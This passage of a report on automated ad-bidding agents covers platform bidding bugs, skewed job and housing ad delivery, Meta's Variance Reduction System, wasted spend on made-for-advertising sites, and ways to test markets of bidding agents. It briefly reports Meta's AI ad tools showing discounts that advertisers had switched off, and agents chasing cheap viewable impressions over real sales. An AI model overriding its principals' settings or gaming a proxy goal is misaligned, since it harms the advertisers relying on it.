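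A fault in May 2025 had the opposite effect and stopped some campaigns from spending. It began on May 15 and affected campaigns set to bid only for customers who had never bought from the advertiser, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Spending Bug With New Customer Acquisition Since May 15* (2025). PPC News Feed's *Google Ads Spend Drop Linked to Global Bidding Bug* (2025) reports that the problem was worldwide and that Google confirmed it on May 16. Google advised advertisers to bid for existing customers as well until it had a fix, which got ads running again but meant paying to reach people the advertisers had chosen to exclude. Google's liaison to advertisers said on May 19 that engineers had "fully mitigated" the fault, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads bug stalls spending for New Customer Acquisition* (2025).

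In another case, Google used one advertiser's account and budget to advertise a different advertiser's products. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Million Dollar Credits Bug For Local Service Ads* (2024) says Google took down its ad reporting while it dealt with the problem and promised credits. Around the same time, some advertisers were told to expect credits of $6 million and $16 million because of an unrelated bug.

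### Mistakes on open exchanges

Human error caused the best-known accident on the open exchange. On a Tuesday evening in December 2018, a Google team that teaches customers to use its ad-buying software submitted a live order during a training exercise, and blank yellow rectangles appeared in ad slots across the United States and Australia for 45 minutes. AdExchanger's *Multimillion-Dollar Oops! Google Will Pay Publishers* reports that the order went through DV360, under the account of an Australian fashion retailer uninvolved in the mistake, and bought space on two exchanges.

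A mistaken ad order offered more than $25 per thousand impressions, which usually cost $2 to $4, according to Neowin's *Google trainee potentially causes firm $10 million in losses after goof*. AdExchanger confirmed at least $1.6 million of spending, and its sources thought the total might exceed $10 million. At Mediavine, a company that manages ads for publishers, hourly ad spending rose by 840%. The software seems to have worked properly, carrying out the order on thousands of sites.

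Google said the mistake hadn't affected other advertisers. This is hard to accept if it means they lost nothing, since another bidder could have won every slot that showed a yellow rectangle. Google paid the publishers, said it was conducting a post-mortem and promised safeguards, but it does not appear to have published the findings.

For 40 seconds on March 15, 2024, a server problem at the exchange company PubMatic sent publishers bids that appeared to be as high as $1 billion CPM. AdMonsters' *A Pubmatic Server Anomaly, $1 Billion CPMs, and a Complicated Programmatic Ecosystem* reports that an analytics firm put the apparent bids at tens of millions of dollars, perhaps as much as $100 million. At one company, an apparent gain of $15 million was worth about $600. The error did little harm, and nobody had to recover money, because PubMatic said it would pay publishers according to the advertisers'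 actual bids. But publishers' software often compares bids from several exchanges, so some of the false bids may have beaten real ones.

Bugs can also remove a price limit that sellers depend on. On February 13, 2023, Unity, which sells ads in mobile games, failed to enforce publishers' reserve prices for almost three and a half hours because of a bug, according to its notice *Publisher floors unmet* (2023).

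### Incidents in 2026

The most widely reported delivery problem of 2026 was underspending in ChatGPT, where OpenAI began testing ads in February. *As OpenAI's ChatGPT ad delivery improves* (Scanlon, 2026) describes an advertiser that spent only $2,500 in four weeks of the $250,000 it had committed. Digiday's *ChatGPT ad delivery struggles are testing advertiser patience* reports that others had spent less than a tenth of the same commitment. The Keyword, citing CNBC, adds that a fault in OpenAI's software kept advertisers from seeing their campaign data, which made it harder to tell what was wrong.

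The underspending may not have been a fault. Scanlon says OpenAI was introducing ads cautiously, and delivery had improved by late May. OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* says that spending can fluctuate during the test as the company improves its systems, and that campaigns aimed at conversions are meant to get better results, not just to spend the budget. An agent that finds few good impressions should leave money unspent, so an outside observer may not be able to tell it from a broken one.

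Two other incidents involved billing and ad content, not bids. In September, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Ads Giving Credits, Advertisers Spending Credits* that Google had sometimes withdrawn promotional credits after advertisers had spent them, leaving them over budget. In November, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts* that Meta's AI tools had shown customers discount offers even though advertisers had switched promotions off. Advertisers had made similar complaints a year earlier. One consultant said Meta's AI had advertised 100% off because the account contained codes for sending free gifts. An error like that could cost a shop more than an inflated CPM, even if every bid was correct.

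No comparable bidding failure on an open exchange seems to have become public in 2026. That may be as much because failures go undisclosed as because the software is reliable.

### The causes compared

Most of the documented failures probably began in a component that many agents share, but the evidence is much stronger for some failures than for others.

| Incident | Most likely origin | Main evidence |
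|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2018 | Human error | Google's statement |
| Google, December 2021 | Shared component | Google's statement |
| Unity, February 2023 | Shared component of the auction | Unity's notice |
| Meta, April 2023 | Shared component, perhaps made worse by interaction | Brief statements from Meta, advertisers' accounts |
| Meta, February 2024 | Shared component, perhaps made worse by interaction | Two named agencies |
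| PubMatic, March 2024 | Shared component of the exchange | PubMatic's statement |
| Google, May 2025 | Shared component | Google's statements |
| Meta, late 2025 | Unclear, possibly a shared component | Anonymous advertisers |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | Unclear, possibly no fault | Mostly anonymous advertisers |

None of these is clearly a fault in one agent. Even the Obvi campaign that spent $6,000 in an hour may not be, because Meta runs the same software for many advertisers and Obvi could see only its own account. Faults in a single agent are probably common on the open exchange, where firms write their own software. They rarely become news because they mostly hurt the firm that made the mistake, which has little reason to publicize it.

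No one has shown that agents working as designed caused a sudden loss on this scale just by reacting to one another. Overture's bid cycles involved such agents, but the cycles were a lasting pattern rather than an accident. After Google's deliberate change in August 2026, prices also moved for campaigns whose own bidding rules had stayed the same. Harmful interactions between agents would be easy to miss, because each company could check its own agent and find nothing wrong.

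Shared software can move money between companies even when it isn't malfunctioning. AdExchanger's *What’s behind PubMatic’s missing $5 million in 2024 revenue?* (2024) reports that Google's DV360 used to bid slightly more when an exchange labeled its auctions as second-price. After Google updated this logic, PubMatic cut its revenue forecast for the year by about $5 million. A source at another exchange said revenue there had gone up.

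### Detection, stopping and compensation

Outsiders often notice a failure quickly but can't stop it. Publishers saw the yellow ads almost at once but didn't know whether the cause was malware or a trader's error. In April 2023, Meta's advertisers could pause their own campaigns, but much of the money had been spent before they woke up. Advertisers who missed the news might never have known, because Meta put no alert in their accounts, although it had used emails and in-account notices to promote the product that failed.

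Underspending is easier to overlook than overspending because it doesn't produce an unexpectedly large bill. It is also harder to compensate. An advertiser whose campaign stopped for four days in May 2025 kept its money but lost any sales the ads would have brought, and no refund rule covers lost sales. Slow overcharging can last the longest. In early 2024, Google told DV360 customers that it had overcharged them for some impressions between July and December 2023. AdExchanger's *How Facebook Profits From Overspending Errors; And, Speaking Of … (Hi, Google)* reports that five buyers asked which impressions were involved and got no clear answer.

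Publishers did best in the 2018 case because Google paid them for the ads they had shown. Advertisers generally fare worse. After the February 2024 failure, Williams needed several attempts to get Meta to respond, and the refund took almost a month. Meta and Google have often repaid advertisers in credits that can only buy more ads from the same company. A small business can't pay its rent with these credits, while the platform keeps the original payment as revenue or, at worst for the platform, has had an interest-free loan.

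### What a public incident report would need

Much of this record depends on trade journalists and on advertisers who want refunds or fear offending a platform they need. The AI Incident Database's February 2024 entry, *Meta's AI Ad Platform Reportedly Causes Overspending and Poor Performance*, is based on a single news report. The companies that run the platforms hold the bid records that could confirm or correct these accounts.

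Unity's notice about reserve prices is a useful start because it gives the times when the failure began and ended, to the minute. But it doesn't explain the bug, say how many publishers were affected or mention compensation. A full report would identify the faulty component, the limits that failed, how many accounts were affected and how much they overpaid. It would also explain who noticed the problem, how the company stopped it and how it calculated refunds.

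To show whether a fault affected the wider market, the report would need to give prices from before, during and after the failure, including those paid by advertisers whose agents still worked. For April 2023, Meta could compare second-price auctions in which only one agent had lost its cap with those in which several had. If prices jumped only in the auctions with several, those agents were probably bidding one another up. If prices jumped just as much in the auctions with one, the cause was more likely an error in the pricing or billing system.

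## What harm arises when every agent works as intended?

Bidding agents can also do harm while following their instructions correctly. They can show a job or housing ad mostly to one sex or race when the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. They can also spend advertisers' money on web pages that exist mainly to carry ads, even though no advertiser chose to fund those pages.

### An ad for everyone that reached more men

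Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested a Facebook ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and math. They ran a separate campaign in each of 191 countries, all targeting both men and women aged 18 and over. The maximum bid started at 20 cents per click, and they raised it to at most 60 cents in 29 countries where too few people saw the ad.

The ad reached over 20% more men than women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with men receiving 45% more impressions than women.

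Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of impressions, against 0.131%), so lower interest doesn't seem to explain why it reached fewer women. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap in people reached did not depend on how a country scored on World Bank measures of women's education, work and legal equality.

Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that other advertisers' bids make women more expensive to reach. Facebook's suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women on average, and the premium was largest for women aged 25 to 44. This may be because women who clicked on ads were more likely to buy. At one online retailer, they were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts, so their clicks were probably worth more to the shop. A careers site that bids the same for everyone will then lose more auctions for women than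 for men. The site couldn't tell this from its own bills. It paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes, probably because it lost the auctions that would have cost more.

The ad also reached more men on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter. On Instagram, women received about one impression in seven, although men there were more likely to click.

### How equal bids produce an unequal audience

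Suppose a careers site's agent values every viewer equally and is set to buy as many impressions as its budget allows. It bids in second-price auctions for 8,000 men and 8,000 women, and makes the same bid for everyone. Shops bid more for women, so the top rival bids are spread evenly between $4 and $12 CPM for women and between $2 and $10 CPM for men.

| Budget | Bid (CPM) | Men reached | Women reached | Share of men |
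|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4 | 2,000 | 0 | 100% |
| $26 | $6 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| $54 | $8 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| $112 | $12 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 50% |

The agent has no information about anyone's sex. It first buys the ad views that offer the most for their price, which is the right solution to the standard bidding problem, and more of those views come from men.

In this example, an agent could correct the imbalance with the same $26 by bidding about $4.90 for men and $6.90 for women. It would reach roughly 2,900 of each, and its total audience would shrink by only 3%. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to even out their audience with campaigns aimed at one sex, but Facebook rejected the ad because its anti-discrimination policy doesn't allow job ads to exclude either sex, even for this purpose.

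### Competition or prediction?

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence for this explanation suggestive because they could not see rival bids or the platform's algorithm. Their click data show that women were no less likely than men to click, but Facebook's software could have wrongly predicted that they would be.

Such predictions matter because Facebook uses them to rank ads. It multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, and adds a score for the ad's quality. Leaving quality aside, suppose a logging company bids $1 per click. If the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click, the bid counts as 2 cents for each man and 1 cent for each woman. If the best rival offer is 1.5 cents for everyone, the ad reaches every man and no women, although women cost no more to reach than men.

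In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested the two causes separately. To measure the effect of competition, they kept the ad and target audience fixed and varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. The people shown the ad were over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones. This shift is in the direction the example above predicts, which supports Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation.

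To measure the effect of the platform's predictions, researchers ran different ads at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so all the ads faced the same rivals. Competition alone would have given the ads similar audiences, though not necessarily balanced ones. Instead, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white in the most extreme case. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was up to 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was up to 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from 51% to over 72% Black.

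These differences could still have come from users' reactions, if men had clicked on the lumber ads early on and the software had learned from that. Ali and colleagues tested this with photographs that were 98% transparent, which looked like blank white squares to people but kept the image data in the file. Among all US users, the invisible pictures chosen to appeal to men reached an audience about 60% male, and those chosen to appeal to women reached one about 45% male. The visible versions had nearly the same effect. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and steering the ads accordingly.

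In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women shown each ad had reversed, though neither sex's click rate had changed significantly.

An advertiser can do little about this alone. A larger budget may offset the effect of competition, and a different picture may change the prediction, but the advertiser can't see or correct it. For job and housing ads, the advertiser also can't choose its audience by sex.

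### Meta's variance reduction system

On June 21, 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta over its delivery of housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, says the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on legally protected characteristics to decide who saw these ads. Meta denied wrongdoing, Reuters (2022) reported, but paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. In January 2023, the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for the system, with court oversight until June 27, 2026.

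VRS compares two groups. The eligible audience consists of the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any ad on Meta, and the actual audience consists of those who have seen this one. For each ad, the system calculates

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − actual share|

where each share is a demographic group's portion of the impressions and the sum runs over the groups. If men make up 50% of the eligible audience and 65% of the actual one, the variance is ½ × (15% + 15%), or 15%. In other words, 15% of the impressions would have to move from men to women to match the eligible audience.

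*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system repeatedly measures the variance while the ad runs and adjusts the advertiser's bids with an extra multiplier. In the logging example, a multiplier of 1.6 for women would raise the ad's offer from 1 cent to 1.6 cents, enough to beat the rival's 1.5 cents.

The part of the system that chooses the adjustment doesn't receive a user's sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance to predict whether a higher or lower bid would bring the audience closer to the target. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if this works, the result is the same as if the system had used those characteristics directly. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes and adds random noise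 to protect privacy.

### What the system achieved

Meta has to keep variance low for a set share of housing ads. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta met every target for ads with more than 1,000 impressions from May to August 2024.

| Requirement | Target share of ads | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
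| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, but it ran no test ads and received no data on what advertisers paid.

Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical test ads, each with a $20 budget, and switched VRS on for one ad in each pair by labeling it as a housing ad. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them VRS brought it below 5%. Variance by sex was mostly low even without VRS. The test somewhat favors VRS because the researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience and used the average audience of the VRS ads as their baseline. Even so, VRS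 clearly brought the audiences of very different ads closer together.

VRS ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. Some loss is to be expected when an agent has to pass up bargains, but the disadvantaged group didn't always benefit. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both groups saw the ad less often, which researchers call leveling down.

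Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and running a separate campaign for each group. This reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers couldn't do this because they don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes.

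Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement's terms. The targets count impressions instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also count every ad equally, however many impressions it gets. In a sample of political ads on Meta, the 19% of ads with the most impressions accounted for 79% of the total. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, although there is no evidence that it does.

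Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where it had no legal targets to meet. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair-product ad as a housing ad, its audience was 43% to 44% Black. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, the audience was 55% to 60% Black, close to the 60% to 65% without VRS. Meta planned to add insurance and other financial ads in early 2025.

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the system is still running. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no review of any period after August 2024, and court oversight was due to end in June 2026.

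VRS shows that a platform can reduce skew by changing how some of its agents bid. But it doesn't change the rest of the market, so shops still bid more for the same users, and housing advertisers bear the cost of competing with them. To share that cost, Meta would have to change the auction. Imana and colleagues suggest that it could rank or price these ads differently so that it pays part of the cost, or guarantee that VRS doesn't reduce an ad's total impressions.

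### Why agents buy space on poor pages

Skewed delivery harms people who never see an ad. Advertisers also lose when their agents buy space on made-for-advertising (MFA) sites, which publish cheap content mainly to show as many ads as possible. An agent can favor these sites when its goal only roughly matches what the advertiser wants.

Many advertisers ask for viewable impressions at a low price. By the usual industry standard, a display ad is viewable if at least half of it is on the screen for one second. Suppose a news site charges $4 per thousand impressions, and 60% of them are viewable. A made-for-advertising (MFA) site charges $1.50, and 90% are viewable because its ads stay on screen as the reader scrolls. A thousand viewable impressions then cost $6.67 on the news site and $1.67 on the MFA site, so an agent told to minimize that cost will buy from the MFA site. But if it takes 10,000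 viewable impressions to make a sale on the news site and 100,000 on the MFA site, each sale costs about $67 on the news site and $167 on the MFA site.

The site's owner can adapt its pages to whatever the agents pay for. It can pin ads to the screen if they pay for viewability, or spread one article over 20 pages or reload the ads every few seconds if they pay for volume. Suppose each visitor sees 20 ads at $1.50 per thousand impressions, so each visit brings in 3 cents before fees. If the owner can attract visitors for 2 cents each, perhaps by buying ads on other sites, it earns a cent per visit before fees and has a reason to buy as many visits as it can.

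None of this requires fraud, because real people may see every ad. Invalid traffic, by contrast, is impressions and clicks that don't come from genuine users, such as those from bots. A bot can load a page and keep an ad on screen for a second as easily as a person can.

Paying for conversions helps only if they are hard to fake. A bot can fill in a sign-up form, but it would have to spend money to fake a purchase. Suppose an advertiser will pay $5 per sign-up, and one impression in 1,000 on a site normally leads to one. Each impression is worth half a cent, or $5 per thousand impressions (CPM). If bots raise the apparent rate to one in 100, the agent's value model will overestimate the site's value, and the agent will raise its bids to as much as $50 CPM. The agent would be bidding as intended, given its data, and the advertiser might notice the problem only when none of the new customers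 bought anything.

### What the audits show

The Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, has the best public figures on wasted ad spending. In a 2023 study of 21 advertisers and $123 million of spending, it found that 36 cents of each dollar entering a demand-side platform effectively reached consumers. Fees took 29 cents, and the other 35 cents went to made-for-advertising sites, invalid traffic, and ads that were not viewable or measurable.

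The ANA now publishes these figures quarterly. Its benchmark matches DSPs' records of individual impressions with those from firms that check ad quality, so it is closer to an audit than a vendor's estimate is, although one of the ANA's partners, Fiducia, sells technology for this work.

| Period | Spending on good impressions | Spending on MFA sites | Invalid traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.0% | Not comparable | Not comparable |
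| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 43.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45.1% | Not stated | 0.1% |

A good impression here is viewable, measurable, free of detected fraud and not on an MFA site. MFA spending fell sharply at first. According to MediaPost's *ANA Finds Programmatic 'Waste' Has Increased 34% In Two Years*, MFA sites accounted for two-thirds of the waste in ANA's first report, in June 2023, but a median of 0.8% by mid-2025. HispanicAd's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025), which republishes ANA's findings, credits the decline in MFA spending for much of the improvement up to early 2025. ANA (2025) reported a record low of 0.39% for the third quarter of that year.

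ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) calls the increase to 1.1% the first meaningful rise and warns of growing types of MFA content such as "AI slop" (low-quality material made with AI). Cheaper writing would make such sites more profitable, but the figures don't show that AI caused the rise. The number of advertisers supplying data also grew from 35 to 66 that quarter, and the newcomers may have been less careful buyers.

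The second-quarter figures are the latest. ANA (2026) calls the 45.1% spent on good impressions a record, although its third-quarter 2025 release gave 47.1%, presumably calculated differently. The release gives no MFA share, so it is unclear whether the rise continued.

The low fraud figures may understate the problem. Advertisers volunteer for the benchmark, so they probably watch their spending more closely than most. Some fraud may be among the impressions that nobody could measure, which accounted for 22.7% of spending by the weaker half of advertisers in the second quarter. The quality test covers only impressions, so it doesn't establish whether sign-ups or sales were real.

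The benchmark gives mixed support to the idea that chasing low prices causes the waste. In the second quarter, the weaker half paid less per thousand impressions than the stronger half ($6.55 against $7.90) but more per thousand good impressions ($13.80 against $11.94). That is consistent with an agent buying cheap, low-quality ad space. In the first quarter, however, the weaker half paid more by both measures, and the stronger half spent a slightly larger share of its money on MFA sites (1.1% against 0.8%). Most of the difference between the two halves came from ads that were not viewable or measurable.

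### When one advertiser's fix is enough

An advertiser can keep its own money away from MFA sites without any change to the auction. It can block known MFA sites, give its agent a goal that is harder to fake, or buy through private marketplaces, where the sellers are known. The law firm Reed Smith, summarizing the 2023 study, notes that open-market buying usually brings more MFA impressions than private deals do.

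Advertisers in the benchmark moved spending from the open market to private marketplaces. The open market received 59% of spending in 2023, but by the second quarter of 2025 private marketplaces received nearly 88% (ANA, 2025). In early 2026, the private marketplace share had fallen to just over 60% and the MFA share had risen. Because the benchmark's participants had changed, it is hard to tell whether the fall and the rise are connected.

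When one advertiser leaves, the site can sell the same space to another agent at a slightly lower price. In the earlier example, the site still breaks even if its price falls from $1.50 to $1 CPM, because 20 ads then earn the 2 cents that a visitor costs. If enough advertisers leave, the site is no longer worth running. Until then, the lower price makes the site look like a better bargain to agents that still buy on price and viewability.

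Exchanges could speed this up by refusing to sell space on MFA sites, which would protect advertisers who don't keep their own lists. But both exchanges and advertisers would have to keep adding new sites to their lists, and AI has made it cheaper to fill those sites with text.

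## How can a whole market of agents be measured?

Platforms usually try out a new bidding algorithm in an A/B test. They apply it to a random half of their campaigns or users, the treatment group, and compare the results with those of the other half, the control group. The comparison works only if the new algorithm doesn't affect the control group. In an ad auction it usually does, because the two groups share rivals and often budgets. This effect, called interference, can make a change look like a gain when it only moves money from one group to the other.

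### How an ordinary test misleads

Suppose two campaigns each bid $4 CPM for the same 10,000 impressions in second-price auctions. Each wins half of them and pays $20. The platform then tests a feature that raises bids by 1% by giving it to one campaign. That campaign now bids $4.04, wins all 10,000 impressions at its rival's bid of $4 and pays $40, while the other pays nothing. The feature looks like a huge success, although total revenue is still $40. If the platform gives it to both campaigns, they tie again at $4.04 and revenue rises by 1%, to $40.40.

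The platform could split users instead of campaigns, so that all the bidders in any one auction belong to the same group. But each campaign's budget would still cover both groups. Suppose 1,000 campaigns each spend their full $100 every day, half of it on each group of users. A new algorithm that spends faster on the treated users might take $60 of each budget and leave $40 for the others. The test would then show 50% more revenue from treated users. After a full launch, the campaigns would still spend a total of $100,000 a day.

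Basse, Soufiani and Lambert analyzed both problems in *Randomization and the Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments* (2016). They show that a test of a change in bids is unbiased if all the bidders in an auction are in the same group, but can be badly wrong if they aren't. Tests of throttling can also be badly wrong, but the error is much smaller if each advertiser has a separate budget for each group. In the example, every campaign would have $50 for treated users and $50 for untreated ones. Both groups would bring in $50,000, and the test would correctly show no gain.

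Researchers at LinkedIn turned this idea into a complete test design, described in *Trustworthy and Powerful Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2021). The platform randomly divides its users into two equal groups and splits each campaign into two copies, each with half the budget. One copy bids only for the first group and the other only for the second. This creates two half-size markets with the same advertisers, and the platform changes the algorithm in one. The team reports that in an ordinary test, competition between the groups could cause an error of up to 230% of the effect under study.

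A half-size market differs somewhat from the full one. A small campaign that makes ten sales a week will make about five in each half, so each copy has less data to learn from. If both copies share a value model, what the model learns in one market can affect the other. Advertisers also see a single account that combines the two copies, so the test can't show how they would change their budgets and targets in response to the new algorithm. Some advertisers made such changes after Google's change of August 2026.

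### Testing whole clusters of competitors

Some tests have to split advertisers instead of users. To find out whether free ad credits change what advertisers do, a platform has to give credits to some advertisers and not others. It can still limit interference by assigning whole clusters of competitors together, so that most campaigns that bid against each other are in the same group. For example, the two $4 campaigns would either both get the new feature or both go without it.

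The platform first has to work out who competes with whom. *LACRM* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researchers at the Chinese online retailer JD.com built to do this. A large language model writes a profile of each advertiser and of the rivals it is likely to face. A second model then ranks those rivals using auction records. The ranking has to work in both directions because rivalry is usually one-sided. For example, a big brand's store can take many customers from a small accessory shop without losing any to it. Of 70 million observed links between competitors, 77% ran in one direction only.

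Weaker rivalries also change quickly. In a given week, fewer than 3% of an advertiser's ten strongest rivalries were new, meaning they had been too weak to count in each of the previous four weeks. About 40% of the top 100 were new. Clusters based on last month's auctions would therefore keep the closest rivals together but miss many of the weaker ones.

The researchers ran two live tests, each with about 100,000 advertisers grouped into 200 clusters. In each test, they randomly assigned half the clusters to treatment and half to control, recorded results for a week before treatment began, and then ran the test for 14 days. They estimated the effect by comparing how much each group had changed. For example, if revenue had grown by 5% in the treated clusters and 3% in the control clusters, the estimated effect would be about 2%. Clustering makes small effects harder to detect because all the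 advertisers in a cluster are assigned together, which leaves only 200 independent assignments per test.

In the first test, the agents in both groups ran the same bidding software but received different information about their rivals. Treated agents used LACRM's estimates, and the others used the platform's older rules, which were based on factors such as product category and type of shop. Ad revenue was 1.73% higher with LACRM, and the rate at which campaigns met their daily budget targets was 0.91 percentage points higher. In the second test, both groups received the same total amount of ad credits, but the platform used LACRM to decide how to distribute them in the treated group. Revenue was 1.14% higher in that group. Both results were statistically significant.

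Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some interference may remain. They drew the clusters from LACRM's own map of the market, so rivals that LACRM failed to recognize could have ended up in opposite groups. Advertisers outside the test may be a bigger problem. The offline data covered over a million active merchants, which suggests that most advertisers were in neither group. If the treated agents won impressions from these advertisers, the platform's total revenue rose by less than the test implies, and some of the gain would disappear once everyone used the system. Higher revenue also doesn't mean that advertisers got more for their money.

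### What the switch to first-price auctions revealed

When a platform changes its auction rule for everyone, researchers can watch a whole market of agents adapt. *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) studies an unnamed platform that moved from second-price to first-price auctions in early 2019. It compares a large US website with foreign sites that had not yet switched. Prices and revenue on the US site rose after the switch and returned to their expected levels about five weeks later.

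*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021), by Goke and colleagues, covers four switches in auction format on the exchange Xandr. Publishers switched at different times, so those still using the old format provided a comparison. Prices jumped by 35% to 75% right after a switch. According to Alcobendas and Zeithammer, who summarize the study, average prices returned to their old level within 60 days. Bidders did not all respond equally well, and in three of the four switches the exchange's own bidder saw a smaller price increase than the others.

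Interference can affect these comparisons too. Publishers under the old and new rules sold to many of the same bidders. If higher prices at one publisher led bidders to spend more at another, prices there would also rise, and the measured jump would be too small. Bichler and colleagues, citing private communication with a large ad exchange, say that even the exchanges struggle to isolate the effect on their own revenue.

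The temporary jump suggests that agents first bid too much and then learned to shade their bids. Alcobendas and Zeithammer tested this with 19 million bids that four large DSPs placed for 11 long-running ads. They assumed that a bidder's average bid for an ad under the second-price rule showed what an impression was worth to it. They then worked out the lowest value that could justify each bid under the first-price rule:

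value > b + s·G(b − s) / (G(b) − G(b − s))

Here b is the bid, s is an amount by which the bidder could have lowered it, and G is the chance of winning at a given bid. Suppose a $5 bid wins 40% of the time and a $4 bid would win 30% of the time. With s at $1, the formula gives 5 + 0.3/0.1, or $8. A bidder that values the impression at $6 should therefore not bid $5, because it would make an average profit of 40 cents, compared with 60 cents at $4.

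Bids fell by only about 5% on average after the switch, and the price per impression for these ads rose by about 35%. The bids made sense only if the ads had become at least 30% more valuable on average. This gap didn't shrink over three months, and at the end of them bids were still too high for about three quarters of the ads. The result depends partly on how one measures the ads' value before the switch. When Alcobendas and Zeithammer used each ad's highest weekly average bid from that period, bids were still too high in most weeks for seven of the 11 ads.

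Adjustment varied even within a single DSP. One DSP cut its bids for one ad by about 30% in the first month and raised them by 24% for another. Each of the three DSPs with several ads in the data consistently bid too much for at least one of them. Most of the ads also won more impressions than before for at least two months, which would be unexpected if the agents had noticed the higher prices. Since prices across the site had recovered long before, Alcobendas and Zeithammer conclude that something else must have changed, such as the bids for newer ads or the behavior of other bidders.

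These 11 ads ran much longer than most campaigns, so they are not typical. The formula also assumes that agents seek profit. An agent that tries to win as much value as its return target allows has less reason to shade its bids, so some of what looks like slow learning may be due to a different goal.

The temporary rise in revenue shows that short tests can mislead. On the US site, revenue was significantly above its expected level only in the second and third weeks. A test that ended then would have shown a gain from the first-price rule, but that gain was gone two weeks later. The JD.com tests lasted 14 days, though they changed the information that agents receive, which is a smaller shock than changing how everyone pays.

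### Inferring values from low regret

Alcobendas and Zeithammer could use the months before the switch to estimate what each ad was worth. Researchers usually have no such period, so they have traditionally assumed that the market is in equilibrium and calculated which values would make the observed bids optimal. That assumption is doubtful for agents that are still learning.

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that each advertiser had low regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have done much better over the whole period. For example, if an advertiser bid $2 per click in a search auction and the platform's records show what two other bids would have brought, the assumption implies that neither would have left the advertiser much better off.

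| Bid per click | Clicks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 70 | $55 |
| $2.00 (actual bid) | 100 | $100 |
| $2.50 | 120 | $160 |

If the advertiser had no regret, the 30 clicks it gained by bidding $2 instead of $1.50 must have been worth at least the extra $45 they cost, so each click is worth at least $1.50. The 20 further clicks it could have had at $2.50 can't have been worth more than the extra $60 they would have cost, so each click is worth at most $3. If the advertiser's regret could be as high as $6, the range widens to $1.30 to $3.30.

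For some bidding records, every possible value per click implies some regret. The value that implies the least regret is then used as the estimate, and the amount of that regret indicates how well the advertiser learned. Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and found that advertisers typically bid around 60% of what a click was worth to them. This is plausible because bidding one's full value is often not the best strategy in auctions for ranked ad positions. Regret varied between keywords, so low-regret learning described some bids much better than others.

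Alcobendas and Zeithammer note that a bound like theirs can also hold for bidders that are merely learning with low regret. Both methods depend on knowing the agent's goal. If an agent has a target cost per sale, a calculation based on profit could give the wrong value even if the agent had zero regret. The Bing method also treats rivals' bids as fixed, so it doesn't estimate what would have happened if rivals had reacted to a different bid.

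### Simulated markets

In a simulator, researchers know every value and can rerun the same day with different agents. Some earlier simulators left out important parts of the market. *AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) reports that one ignored how budgets change from auction to auction, and another drew rival bidders' behavior from a fixed formula.

AuctionNet, from Alibaba and Peking University, simulates a market of 48 bidding agents. A generative model trained on Alibaba's data generates simulated users and estimates how much each is worth to each advertiser. Each simulated period has 48 steps. At every step, each agent chooses a multiplier for a new batch of auctions with second-price rules. The public data set covers 10 million ad opportunities and over 500 million bidding records. More than 1,500 teams entered a 2024 competition that used the simulator.

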